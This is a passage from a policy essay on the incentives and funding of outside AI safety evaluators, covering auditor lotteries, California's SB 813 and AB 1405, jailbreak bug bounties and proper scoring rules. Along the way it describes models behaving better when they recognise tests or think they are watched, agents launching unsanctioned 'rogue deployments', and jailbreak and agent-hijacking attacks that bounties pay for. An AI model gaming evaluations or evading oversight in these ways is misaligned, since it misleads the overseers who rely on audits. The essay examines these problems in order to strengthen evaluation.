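Even those figures can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Gujarat had a similar problem, because plants knew the audit dates in advance and could clean up for the day. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) works through the AI case. Suppose a model fails 10% of its tasks in ordinary use, recognises 80% of test cases as tests, and fails half as often on those. An honest auditor would measure a failure rate of only 6%.

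The proposed remedy is to audit a random sample of the model's real work. Before that work begins, the auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment that fixes the sample without revealing it, so the model cannot tell which tasks the auditor will examine and the auditor cannot change the selection later. The sample also shows whether an evaluator was right to vouch for a particular failure rate, much as the back-checks did in Gujarat. deVadoss tested the idea only on synthetic data, and it requires someone independent of the company to judge which tasks failed. It also helps little with rare failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 tasks, a sample of 1,000 will contain no failures about nine times in ten.

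A lottery is easier to run when auditors are interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and a visit took about a day. AI has far fewer evaluators, and a team that specialises in biological weapons cannot replace one that specialises in hacking. An appointing body could draw by lot within each specialism, although some specialisms may have only two or three qualified teams. New evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest appointments of more than one year for such cases. A single multi-year appointment that the developer cannot shorten or renew would give the evaluator that time without making it depend on being rehired.

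### Evidence from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Like AI evaluators, they estimate a risk that may not materialise for years, if ever. Some agencies charge the issuer, the company that sells the bonds, while others charge the investors who may buy them.

Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Different rating methods alone would not obviously explain this pattern, which suggests that money was involved. But the finding does not show whether the agency favoured valuable clients or companies gave more business to an agency that already thought well of them.

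Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one rating agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and other debts that banks sell to investors in slices. The agency's surveillance team made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades. This suggests that an evaluator's internal organisation matters as well as its contract with the client. It supports separating the staff at Accenture who evaluate Anthropic's models from those who earn money by deploying them.

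In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement under which issuers had to pay credit rating agencies upfront. Upfront payment helps against ratings shopping, because an agency that disappoints the issuer keeps its fee. But issuers could still choose to approach an agency that was likely to view them favourably.

The evidence from credit ratings supports the concern about repeat business more than it supports any particular remedy for AI. Investors have a reason to pay for accurate ratings because they lose money when a borrower defaults. A dangerous model might harm most of the public, but no individual has enough at stake to buy an evaluation, so if developers don't pay, someone else has to pay on the public's behalf.

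### Where the money could come from

Philanthropy is the most developed alternative. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative, helped raise about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND on evaluations for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR's work. In August 2026 METR announced around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC.

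Even when donors pay for an evaluation, the developer still decides whether to invite METR or another evaluator, so it can favour evaluators who share its view of the risk.

Investors also fund evaluators. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Such funding lets a young company operate without immediate sales, but investors eventually expect revenue. If most of that revenue comes from developers, the company will depend on them just as an evaluator on a fixed fee does.

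An industry pool would collect money from several developers and use it to pay evaluators. No single developer would be the evaluator's client, but a voluntary pool could still give a large contributor leverage. If one developer supplied $20 million of a $50 million pool and could leave each year, the managers would have reason to avoid offending it. A compulsory levy would remove the threat of leaving, provided that a fixed rule set each developer's share. The Gujarat study did not test either arrangement, because the researchers had raised the money in its central pool themselves.

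Governments can pay evaluators or employ them directly, as the British government does at the UK AI Security Institute. A publicly funded evaluator doesn't have to worry about losing a client, but ministers can still put pressure on it. They may prefer reassuring reports if they want AI companies to invest in their country, or alarming ones if they want to regulate those companies. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and is unwilling to hold back the industry's growth. An American government evaluator would need a budget and leadership that the president could not easily change.

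Insurers and large customers could also fund or appoint evaluators, since they can lose money if a model fails. Brundage and colleagues want governments to make auditing a condition of some public purchases and to require explicit insurance coverage for AI risks when they buy from the most advanced developers. They also call on insurers, AI companies, donors and investors to fund research into how good the audits are. An insurer that expected to pay for accidents would have a reason to choose a demanding evaluator. However, it would care mainly about losses that its policy covers, and it could lose no more than its total assets, however large the catastrophe.

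### What the new rules leave to developers

California has taken steps towards vetting evaluators, but it still lets developers appoint them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject on September 9, 2026. One of them, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

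SB 813 allows a designated organisation to accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but not on terms that make the payment or its amount depend on the results. The agency must consider whether the organisation reaches its conclusions free from the company's control and does not depend on the company for operations or management. Each organisation must report yearly on funding changes that bear on its independence. When the agency decides whether to suspend or end a designation, the grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, misrepresentations and poor documentation.

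The law does not require developers to hire one of these organisations and has no procedure for assigning one, so a developer can choose whichever designated organisation it prefers, or none. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary. Developers still have a reason to get an audit, because a court hearing a claim that a model caused harm may treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. This also gives them more reason to choose an auditor likely to report favourably.

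This arrangement resembles the one that worked badly in Gujarat, where the state certified auditors and the audited plants chose and paid them. California's ban on result-based pay is an improvement, but it does not affect whom a developer hires next. The law's criteria are a minimum, so the agency could add some of the missing safeguards by also asking whether an organisation lets an independent team repeat a random sample of its work. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which gives the industry a say in how the state vets its auditors.

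AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must open by January 1, 2029, and from that date auditors must register before selling or conducting any audit the law covers. Auditors must refuse work if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer a case to the attorney general. Auditors' registration fees pay for running the system, but not for the audits.

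The legislature weakened one safeguard in AB 1405 before passing it. An earlier version would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. The digest of the final law describes a ban on seeking or accepting such a job only while the auditor is taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore write a favorable report and start negotiating for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends, unless the more general rule on conflicts of interest prevents it.

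CNBC reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the two laws. Developers have reason to welcome official recognition of auditors they can still choose.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also provides for independent verification organisations. According to CNBC, Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft it, had earlier proposed that the government license such organisations to test AI companies against safety criteria. But if licensed evaluators compete for developers' business, they will have the same reason to be lenient that the certified auditors in Gujarat had.

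The White House accord of September 2026 relies even more on the companies. The one-page document makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and a company that honours the pledge to work with an outside evaluator chooses the evaluator itself. CNBC notes that the push for outside evaluators has also not settled what access they will get or whom they will report to.

### Donors' beliefs, small budgets and access

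Outside funders have beliefs about risk too. In the example of the five evaluators, suppose that donors worried about AI support only the two whose initial estimates are 10% and 20%. After the positive test, their estimates rise to 36% and 56%, an average of 46%. A lottery between those two is as one-sided as the developer's choice between the two least worried. An evaluator may also fear that donors who gave because they thought AI was dangerous will lose interest if the evaluator keeps reporting that models are safe.

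This objection is sound, and it means that an evaluator can be independent of developers without being neutral. Donors do have less power over an evaluator than a developer that hires it, pays it and controls its access. METR has also sometimes reported low risk, as when it agreed with Anthropic that the chance of catastrophe from automated research was low. The bias is easier to limit if an evaluator has several funders with different views and could easily replace any of them. The appointing body should also decide who is eligible by testing competence, for example by checking whether candidates can find planted flaws, and should not ask how worried they are. A random draw from the eligible candidates then represents the range of competent opinion, though it cannot show which opinion is correct.

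Money is a more practical limit. METR's $71 million in new commitments is large for a nonprofit evaluator, but Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest an average of at least $400 million a year in evaluation capacity. For a hacking test, 50 unpublished software vulnerabilities would alone cost $2.5 million to $5 million at the prices one evaluator quoted to Axios. A levy could raise more than donors do. At 0.1% of revenue, it would raise $100 million a year from developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion. Until a levy exists, developers could pay their current market-rate fees to an outside body that picks the evaluator. The evaluator would still depend indirectly on developers' money, but developers would no longer control who receives it.

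Access to a developer's systems is the hardest of the three problems, because neither donors nor an appointing body can grant it. Developers have sometimes given access to evaluators with outside funding, including one whose findings were not reassuring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of risks from AI development for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information. METR concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. All four companies took part voluntarily, however, and SB 813 would not require them to do so again.

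An evaluator with secure funding may still learn little if the developer's staff think they could lose their jobs for talking to it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

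Even when the law requires audits, some companies avoid them. Plants in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of water and electricity, yet about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a typical year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that some of these plants were especially dirty. If AI evaluation remains voluntary, the developers with the most to hide will probably decline it, and choosing evaluators by lottery will not change that.

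A developer that wants people to believe its evaluations can give up some of this control in advance. It could sign a standing agreement to give the same access to whichever evaluator an outside body appoints, before it knows the evaluator's name or has seen any results. It would need a right to object to an evaluator with ties to a competitor or poor security, but the agreement should require it to prove the objection, because vetoes without proof would soon restore its power to choose. In the example, a lottery among all five evaluators gives a 60% chance of an estimate above the limit after the positive test. If the developer can strike out one name without giving a reason, the chance falls to 50%, and it falls to 33% with two vetoes and zero with three.

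## Paying for flaws found

A bounty gives an evaluator an extra reason to search hard. A lottery can stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator, but it doesn't add that incentive. If the evaluator in the worked example earns $200,000 for demonstrating the flaw and nothing otherwise, the developer doesn't have to count hours or inspect notes, because an evaluator who skips the search has no chance of being paid. The evaluator also decides where to look, which helps if it knows more than the developer about where flaws tend to be.

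A bounty also pays for evidence that a sceptical developer can check. The positive test in the worked example had a likelihood ratio of 5 and raised the developer's probability of a flaw to only 9%, which was under its release limit. Suppose instead that the evaluator demonstrates the flaw and the developer's staff reproduce it. If the flaw exists, a full search produces such a demonstration half the time. If it doesn't, suppose that mistakes produce a convincing false demonstration one time in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is then 500, which raises the developer's probability from 2% to 91% and the evaluator's from 20% to 99%. Both now want to hold the model back, without the evaluator having had to defend its prior.

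Some people would also use prizes to settle wider arguments about risk. The forum essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests bounties for proving that hypothetical dangers are feasible, for example by getting a model to replicate itself without help in a controlled environment.

### How a difference in beliefs changes the price

An evaluator who cares only about the money, and is neutral about risk, will search if:

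own estimate × chance of finding the flaw if it exists × bounty ≥ cost of effort

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the flaw exists and a 50% chance of finding it if it does. If the search costs $20,000, the bounty must be at least $200,000 for the evaluator to break even. The developer thinks there is only a 1% chance that it will have to pay, so it expects the contract to cost $2,000. If the two sides swap beliefs, the evaluator thinks it has a 1% chance of winning and needs a bounty of at least $2 million, which the developer thinks it has a 10% chance of paying.

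| Evaluator's estimate | Developer's estimate | Smallest bounty that works | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| 20% | 20% | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| 2% | 2% | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
| 2% | 20% | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |

When both sides agree on the chance of finding a flaw if it exists, the developer's expected bounty payment is the cost of the evaluator's effort, multiplied by the developer's estimate of the probability that the flaw exists and divided by the evaluator's estimate. A developer that hires someone ten times as worried as itself therefore expects to pay a tenth of the cost of the work. If the evaluator is a tenth as worried, the developer expects to pay $200,000 for $20,000 of work. It would then do better with a fixed fee and planted flaws, because the cost of that arrangement doesn't depend on what either side believes about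 the real flaw.

The developer saves an average of $18,000 in the first row only if its 2% estimate is correct. If the evaluator's 20% is correct, the developer will pay $20,000 on average and save nothing. If the developer is correct, the evaluator does $20,000 of work for an average return of $2,000. Over 100 such contracts, the evaluator would spend $2 million and expect to collect $200,000. It would either run out of money or conclude that it had been too pessimistic, and either way the developer would lose an evaluator willing to search for flaws on these terms.

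A failed search raises the bounty needed to motivate another. An evaluator who initially sees a 20% chance that a flaw exists should lower that estimate to about 11% after a full search finds nothing. If a second search would again have a 50% chance of finding an existing flaw, the evaluator needs a bounty of $360,000 to attempt it. A developer that keeps the bounty at $200,000 will get only one full search from this evaluator.

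Most people also dislike gambling with their income. Suppose a freelance evaluator has savings of $100,000 and would be as sorry to see them halve as glad to see them double (economists call this logarithmic utility). If a search takes $20,000 of effort and has a 10% chance of earning the bounty, the freelancer would want a bounty of about $665,000, instead of the $200,000 needed to break even on average. An organisation with the same attitude and $1 million in reserves would want about $219,000. A freelancer who thinks the chance is only 2% would want about $5.6 billion, so no realistic bounty would work.

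Adding a fixed fee to the bounty makes the contract less daunting to evaluators, but the fee doesn't reward searching, so the bounty must still cover the full cost of the search.

Caps on payment cause a similar problem. Suppose a developer will pay at most $50,000 for a flaw, and a search has a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. An evaluator who thinks the flaw is 20% likely to exist will spend at most $5,000 on the search, and one who thinks it is 2% likely will spend at most $500. Only an evaluator who thought it at least 80% likely would undertake the full $20,000 search for the money alone.

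### Letting the evaluator choose its contract

The developer may not know how worried an evaluator is. It can find out by offering several combinations of fee and bounty and seeing which one the evaluator picks. Suppose that planted flaws and inspections ensure a full search under every contract, and that both sides agree the search has a 50% chance of finding a flaw if one exists. The last three columns give the total pay that evaluators with different estimates would expect.

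| Contract | Fee | Bounty | At 2% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $25,000 | None | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| B | $22,500 | $100,000 | $23,500 | $27,500 | $32,500 |
| C | $15,000 | $200,000 | $17,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 |

An evaluator who chooses contract B over A gives up $2,500 of its fee for a bounty, which is worthwhile only if its estimate is above 5%. Moving from B to C costs another $7,500 and is worthwhile only if the estimate is above 15%. The choice therefore shows whether the evaluator's estimate is below 5% (A), between 5% and 15% (B), or above 15% (C). Offering more contracts would narrow these ranges.

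The choice is more informative than a statement because choosing falsely costs the evaluator money. An evaluator that puts the risk at 2% but chooses C to seem alarmed would give up $8,000 in expected pay. The developer can also compare the choice with the final report. An evaluator that chose A and then reported a risk of 56% after the positive test would have to explain the number, because choosing A implies a prior below 5%, and a likelihood ratio of 5 cannot raise that above 21%.

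An evaluator's choice can be misread in several ways. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance that the flaw exists, and is certain of finding it if it does, will choose C. So will one who thinks the chance is 20% but expects to find the flaw only half the time. A cautious evaluator may choose A because the pay is certain. And an evaluator who puts the chance at 20%, but fears that developers avoid alarmed evaluators, can hide its views by choosing A. This costs it $10,000, far less than the $150,000 of future profit at stake in the earlier example. An outside body that appoints evaluators could reduce that fear by offering the menu itself and not telling the developer the choice until after making the appointment.

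*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a more general problem in which a payer and a worker disagree about how the world works. The task has three steps and five possible situations. At each step, the payer promises a payment for each situation that might come next, and the worker chooses one of three actions. The action and chance together determine the next situation. The payer knows the true probabilities, while the worker relies on different ones.

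For each action it might want, the payer solves this problem:

minimise the expected payment under the true probabilities

subject to: the action looks best to the worker under the worker's own probabilities, and no payment is negative

The bounty calculation works the same way. The $200,000 must be enough for the evaluator given how likely the evaluator thinks a payout is, but the developer calculates its expected cost from its own estimate of that likelihood.

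On average across 20 randomly generated tasks, the payer promised larger payments when beliefs differed than when they matched, but it paid out less and ended up better off. The worker received less than it had expected, as the alarmed evaluator will if the developer's 2% estimate is correct.

The result doesn't apply when a worried developer hires a calm evaluator. In the simulations, the payer could attach payments to whichever outcomes the worker overestimated the chance of. A calm evaluator overestimates the chance of an empty report, but paying for empty reports would reward the evaluator for not searching. Finding the flaw is the only outcome that searching makes more likely, so the developer has to pay for that, however expensive it is.

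Yılmaz and colleagues also let the payer learn the worker's beliefs over 200 rounds. The payer began with about 300 equally likely candidate sets of beliefs. In each round it drew one candidate, offered the contract that would suit it, watched what the worker did and updated the odds by Bayes' rule. With three steps per round, the payer identified the worker's beliefs whenever they were on the list. With one step per round, it sometimes settled on the wrong beliefs because the worker rarely reached some situations. When the true beliefs weren't on the list, the payer lost less if the list contained close approximations. Even small errors about the worker's beliefs could noticeably change the payments and the payer's losses.

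A developer is in a weaker position than this payer. It doesn't know the true probability of a flaw, it can't see how hard the evaluator searches, and it may commission only a few evaluations a year rather than 200. Yılmaz and colleagues leave hidden actions and theoretical guarantees to future work. A menu looks more practical for evaluation contracts, because the developer can learn something from just one choice by the evaluator.

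### What developers pay now

Developers already offer bounties, mostly on a small scale. Several are for universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get a model to answer questions it should refuse, across a wide range of topics. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers novel ones that draw out detailed information about biological threats, and it gives accepted participants free access for testing. OpenAI (2026) made a temporary programme of this type permanent in July. Both developers choose participants from applicants and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

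In March, OpenAI (2026) also launched a public programme that pays people who report safety problems, such as the hijacking of agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf). Jailbreaks do not qualify. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI pays much more for conventional security vulnerabilities, and raised those bounties sharply in November, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports.

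| Programme | What it pays for | Highest reward | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Novel universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that pass a preset biosafety challenge | $50,000 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, safety | Harmful behaviour by agents and other abuse risks | $7,500 | Briefly |
| Google, AI products | Rogue actions, leaks of sensitive data and other abuse | $20,000 | *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* |
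| OpenAI, security | Exceptional critical software vulnerabilities | $172,000 with bonuses | Help Net Security |

Rewards for jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024 and up to $25,000 in 2025, both times for testing an unreleased system, when a finding could still affect the release. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its top biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000. The bounty formula predicts such increases if jailbreaks become harder to find, since a lower chance of success calls for a larger prize. Greater concern about the harm would also explain them.

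Actual payouts are much smaller than the advertised maximums. When the forum essay appeared, OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded six reports, and its average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. According to the essay, the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but it may also be that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI keeps its payments down. A 10% chance of earning $250 justifies at most $25 worth of effort, so people who put in more are presumably working for reputation, curiosity or the hope of a much larger award.

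### When nobody claims the bounty

An evaluator who searches thoroughly and finds nothing gets no bounty, so they have no financial reason to write up what they tried. Yet that work is valuable. In the example, a full search that finds nothing should lower the evaluator's estimate from 20% to 11% and the developer's from 2% to 1%.

An unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence, because the developer doesn't know whether anyone looked. If there was a 50% chance that someone searched fully, the evaluator should lower its estimate from 20% to about 16%. When a developer cites an unclaimed small prize as proof of safety, the prize may have been too small to attract a full search.

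One remedy is to pay some searchers for their time as well as for the flaws they find. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with two groups of red-teamers. The developer pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and pays members of the public only when they get the model to fulfil a harmful request. It records how many requests each person fulfils and how long it takes, so hours without success also count as evidence about the safeguards.

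Clymer and colleagues would bar contractors from holding shares in the developer and drop those who do much worse than their peers. Dropping weak performers makes sense when each person attempts many requests, because skill soon becomes apparent. It makes less sense when evaluators are looking for a single rare flaw. If the developer's 2% estimate is correct, 99 out of 100 diligent searches will find nothing, and dropping the evaluators who found nothing would punish them for bad luck.

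The bonus also conflicts with the open letter on embedded evaluators, which rules out rewards that depend on findings. A developer can follow that rule by separating the jobs. Bounty hunters can look for flaws, while an embedded evaluator on a fixed fee checks their demonstrations, reviews how much searching took place and estimates the overall risk. The evaluator is then paid the same whether they judge the model safe or dangerous.

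### Who decides what a flaw is worth

A developer that judges its own bounties can save money by calling a flaw minor. It may do so sincerely, because a developer that thinks a type of harm is unlikely will see less value in a demonstration of it. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale under an internal grading rubric and decides by its "sole criteria and discretion" whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information. OpenAI also has discretion over smaller awards for partial success on its biology challenge.

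A finder who feels cheated has little recourse. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, so they cannot publish the evidence and let others judge. The forum essay complains that OpenAI does not publish which reports it has accepted and why.

Evaluators need a larger bounty if they doubt that the developer will pay valid claims. An evaluator at 20% who expects the developer to reject half of them needs $400,000 instead of $200,000. A developer that intends to pay every valid claim would therefore save money by making that promise credible.

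Anthropic has conceded that developers lack a common standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is. When it redeployed its Fable 5 model after a suspension in June 2026, it said such a standard would help developers respond to new jailbreaks and explain the risk to governments. According to Quartz (2026), the draft it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners has four criteria: how much capability an attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily someone could turn the jailbreak into a weapon and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic has invited criticism of the draft and opened a programme for reporting possible hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5.

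A common rubric would narrow the room for dispute, but two people can still disagree about how easy something is to turn into a weapon. What counts as severe also changes over time. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the draft treats a jailbreak as severe only if it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere, or lets them do a harmful hacking task much faster, more cheaply or with much less skill. Anthropic's example is a software flaw that would have been very valuable to attackers before it was publicly disclosed. Help finding it now adds nothing, because scanners and existing models can already find it.

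Judging a claim against the public tools available when the developer rules on it is a reasonable way to measure risk but an awkward basis for pay. If an evaluator sees a 40% chance that public tools will catch up before the ruling, the bounty has to rise from $200,000 to about $333,000 to keep the expected payment the same. The developer can avoid that cost by judging each claim against the tools that were public on the day the claim arrived.

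Fixed tests reduce the need for judgement further. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered its full reward for a single prompt that got the model to answer all five biosafety questions. A developer and a finder who disagree about how dangerous that is can still agree that it happened. For flaws that need more interpretation, the developer could publish anonymised examples of accepted and rejected claims with the amounts paid. It could also deposit the prize money with an outside judge who applies criteria set in advance and earns the same fee whatever the ruling.

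### Duplicate, trivial and lucky reports

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme reserved its $25,000 for the first person to succeed. This stops people from collecting again for a known flaw, but it discourages searching when many others are competing. Suppose ten evaluators search independently, each with a 50% chance of finding a flaw if it exists. If it does, someone will almost certainly find it, but each evaluator has only about a 10% chance of being first. An evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance that the flaw exists would need a bounty of about $1 million, five times what it would need if it searched alone.

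AI tools will probably make duplicate reports more common. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic says that software bugs one model can find are increasingly likely to be found by another. Paying every finder in full would encourage friends to share a discovery and each submit it. It is safer to pay later finders a smaller amount, and only if they can document their own work. The developer also learns how many people found the flaw separately, and if five did, attackers could probably find it too.

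Another remedy is to pay more for findings that differ from earlier ones. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, tried this in two preregistered experiments with 521 and 554 people recruited online. Each participant had three conversations with a small, older language model and tried to get it to produce harassing replies. Software scored every reply from 0 to 1 for harassment, and also scored its novelty by how much its meaning differed from that of the most similar earlier reply.

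Everyone received a base payment. The bonuses worked as follows:

control group: bonus rate × harassment score

novelty group: bonus rate × harassment score × novelty score

In the first experiment, the novelty score ran from 0 to 1, so the novelty group could earn no more than the control group for an equally harassing reply. In the second, it ran from 1 to 2, so the novelty group earned at least as much as the control group. The researchers changed the scale to check whether lower pay, rather than the novelty goal, had reduced effort.

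The control group outscored the novelty group in both experiments on the main measure, harassment multiplied by novelty for the best reply in each conversation (p = 0.025 and 0.037). Rehse and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and these p-values come from reversing a one-sided test. A two-sided test would roughly double them, so the result is only suggestive. The novelty group was significantly worse at eliciting harassment, and its best replies were only slightly more novel.

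In the first experiment, the novelty group produced more novel harassment per unit of bonus money, partly because the formula paid it less. In the second, the group earned more but produced less novel harassment per unit of bonus money. The higher pay also didn't lead people to send significantly more messages.

Rehse and colleagues think many participants found it hard to pursue two goals at once. When the researchers excluded replies with very low harassment scores, the novelty group's remaining replies were consistently more novel, and at some cut-offs the group also did better on the combined measure. This supports setting a minimum standard of harm and paying a novelty bonus only for findings that meet it. Participants may also need to know which areas others have neglected, since a single novelty score shows only that they are repeating something.

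The paper is an unfinished draft, with missing tables and inconsistent participant numbers. The participants weren't specialists. Both groups earned money for results, so the experiments can't show whether a bounty produces more effort than a fixed fee.

Bounties can attract large numbers of trivial reports. The open-source software project curl ended its bounties in January 2026 after a surge of unreliable reports, some of them written with AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safety programme excludes issues that are easy to find or already widely known. In its security programme, OpenAI can add 15% to the bounty for a reproducible proof, according to Clubic.

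A small refundable deposit would discourage people from submitting guesses. A careless report with a one-in-1,000 chance of winning $50,000 is worth $50 to the sender and takes almost no effort to generate. If the sender had to put down a $100 deposit and lost it when the report failed basic checks, they would instead expect to lose about $50. An honest finder with a 90% chance of passing the checks would lose only $10 of the deposit on average. Someone other than the developer should hold the deposits, so that the developer can't collect them by rejecting reports.

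Luck can also produce a report that looks valid. Suppose the developer paid for positive results on tests like the one in the worked example, which comes back positive for 5% of sound models. An evaluator who ran 20 such independent tests on a sound model would have a 64% chance of at least one positive result.

*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar problem among engineers who earn a bonus when a noisy experiment leads their company to launch a new feature. The bonus can tempt them to test poor ideas in the hope of a lucky result. Giving them a share of the feature's long-run value instead may not solve the problem, because the company can recover only a limited amount from an engineer whose feature does harm. In some cases, engineers will run all the worthwhile experiments and no others only if their contract combines an immediate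 bonus with a share of long-run value.

A bounty could follow the same pattern, with half paid when the evaluator demonstrates the flaw and half after another team reproduces it on fresh data. The evaluator would get some money quickly but have less reason to submit flukes. However, the engineers' model depends on the company eventually learning a feature's true value, and a developer may never learn whether a rare flaw would have caused a disaster.

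### Flaws too dangerous or too slow to demonstrate

Nobody should have to help build a biological weapon to prove that a model could assist with one, so developers pay for safer substitutes, such as answers to a preset list of questions. In the scheme that Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as what the model would have said without safeguards).

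A sceptical developer may accept that the safeguards failed and still doubt that the model's answers would help anyone cause harm. The developer and evaluator should therefore agree, before the search begins, how a successful result would affect the release. Otherwise the developer may pay the bounty without accepting that the flaw matters.

Secrecy is easier to justify for these flaws, but screening participants can exclude talented people with no formal record. The forum essay suggests letting them show their skill in a test environment that contains no sensitive information. A developer could then widen the search without first giving its dangerous questions to strangers.

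Some flaws are hard to demonstrate because they seldom appear. OpenAI's safety programme requires an attack that hijacks an agent to work at least half the time. This protects the developer from paying for flukes, but it excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which would succeed about 100 times in 1,000 attempts. The essay argues that the requirement is far too strict and that some flaws should be rewarded even if they appear only once. For repeatable attacks, a better test would be whether the evaluator can run enough trials to establish how often the attack succeeds. The developer could then base the payment on that rate and the harm each success would cause.

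Other harms take too long to appear. A model might gradually weaken its users' judgement, or behave well for years and then fail in circumstances that no tester created. If an evaluator has to wait five years for a $200,000 bounty and values money a year away at 10% less than money now, the bounty has to rise to more than $320,000 to be worth the same to them, and higher still to cover the chance that the developer closes the programme. The developer can instead pay for intermediate findings, such as a demonstration that the model behaves differently when given signs that nobody is watching. Whether such behaviour would eventually lead to serious harm remains a matter of judgement, and the developer has to pay for that judgement separately, either with a fixed fee or based on how accurate the evaluator's stated probabilities turn out to be.

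## Paying for accurate risk estimates

Scoring rules, which pay for a stated probability, suit flaws that nobody can demonstrate safely or quickly. Under a well-designed rule, the evaluator expects to earn the most by reporting its true belief, whatever that belief is. The developer therefore doesn't have to share the evaluator's prior or even know it.

The best-known formula is the quadratic rule, or Brier rule, which began as a way to grade weather forecasts:

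pay = stake × (1 − (outcome − report)²)

The outcome is 1 if the flaw exists and 0 if it doesn't. With a stake of $100,000, an evaluator who reports 20% receives $36,000 if the flaw exists and $96,000 if it doesn't.

To see why honesty pays, suppose the evaluator believes the probability is p and reports r. It expects a squared error of p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². Multiplying this out gives p − 2pr + r², which is the same as p(1 − p) + (r − p)². So:

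expected pay = stake × (1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²)

The evaluator can change only r, which appears only in the last term, and that term is smallest when r equals p. A false report costs the evaluator, on average, the stake times the squared distance between its report and its true belief. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, call a rule strictly proper if the truth is the only report that maximises expected pay. A flat $5 per forecast isn't strictly proper, because it gives the evaluator no reason either to lie or to be accurate.

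An evaluator who sees a 20% chance that the flaw exists expects to earn $84,000 from an honest report. The developer, who sees a 2% chance, expects to pay $94,800 for the same report because it thinks the low payment is unlikely. The developer can narrow this gap with adjustments that don't depend on the report. If it cuts the pay by $20,000 in every case and adds $100,000 if the flaw exists, the evaluator still expects $84,000, but the developer now expects to pay only $76,800.

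Read strictly, the open letter's ban on rewards that depend on findings would also forbid scoring rules. Under the basic rule, an evaluator who honestly reports 50% expects to earn $75,000, while one who honestly reports 2% expects about $98,000. But neither can expect to earn more by reporting the other's number, so the rule doesn't create the temptation that the ban is meant to remove.

### What a false report costs

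If the evaluator whose estimate is 20% reports 2% to please the developer, its expected pay falls by $3,240, from $84,000 to $80,760. But if the lower number raises its chance of winning a follow-on job by 20 percentage points, and that job would bring a profit of $20,000, the lie adds $4,000 in expected profit, which more than covers the loss.

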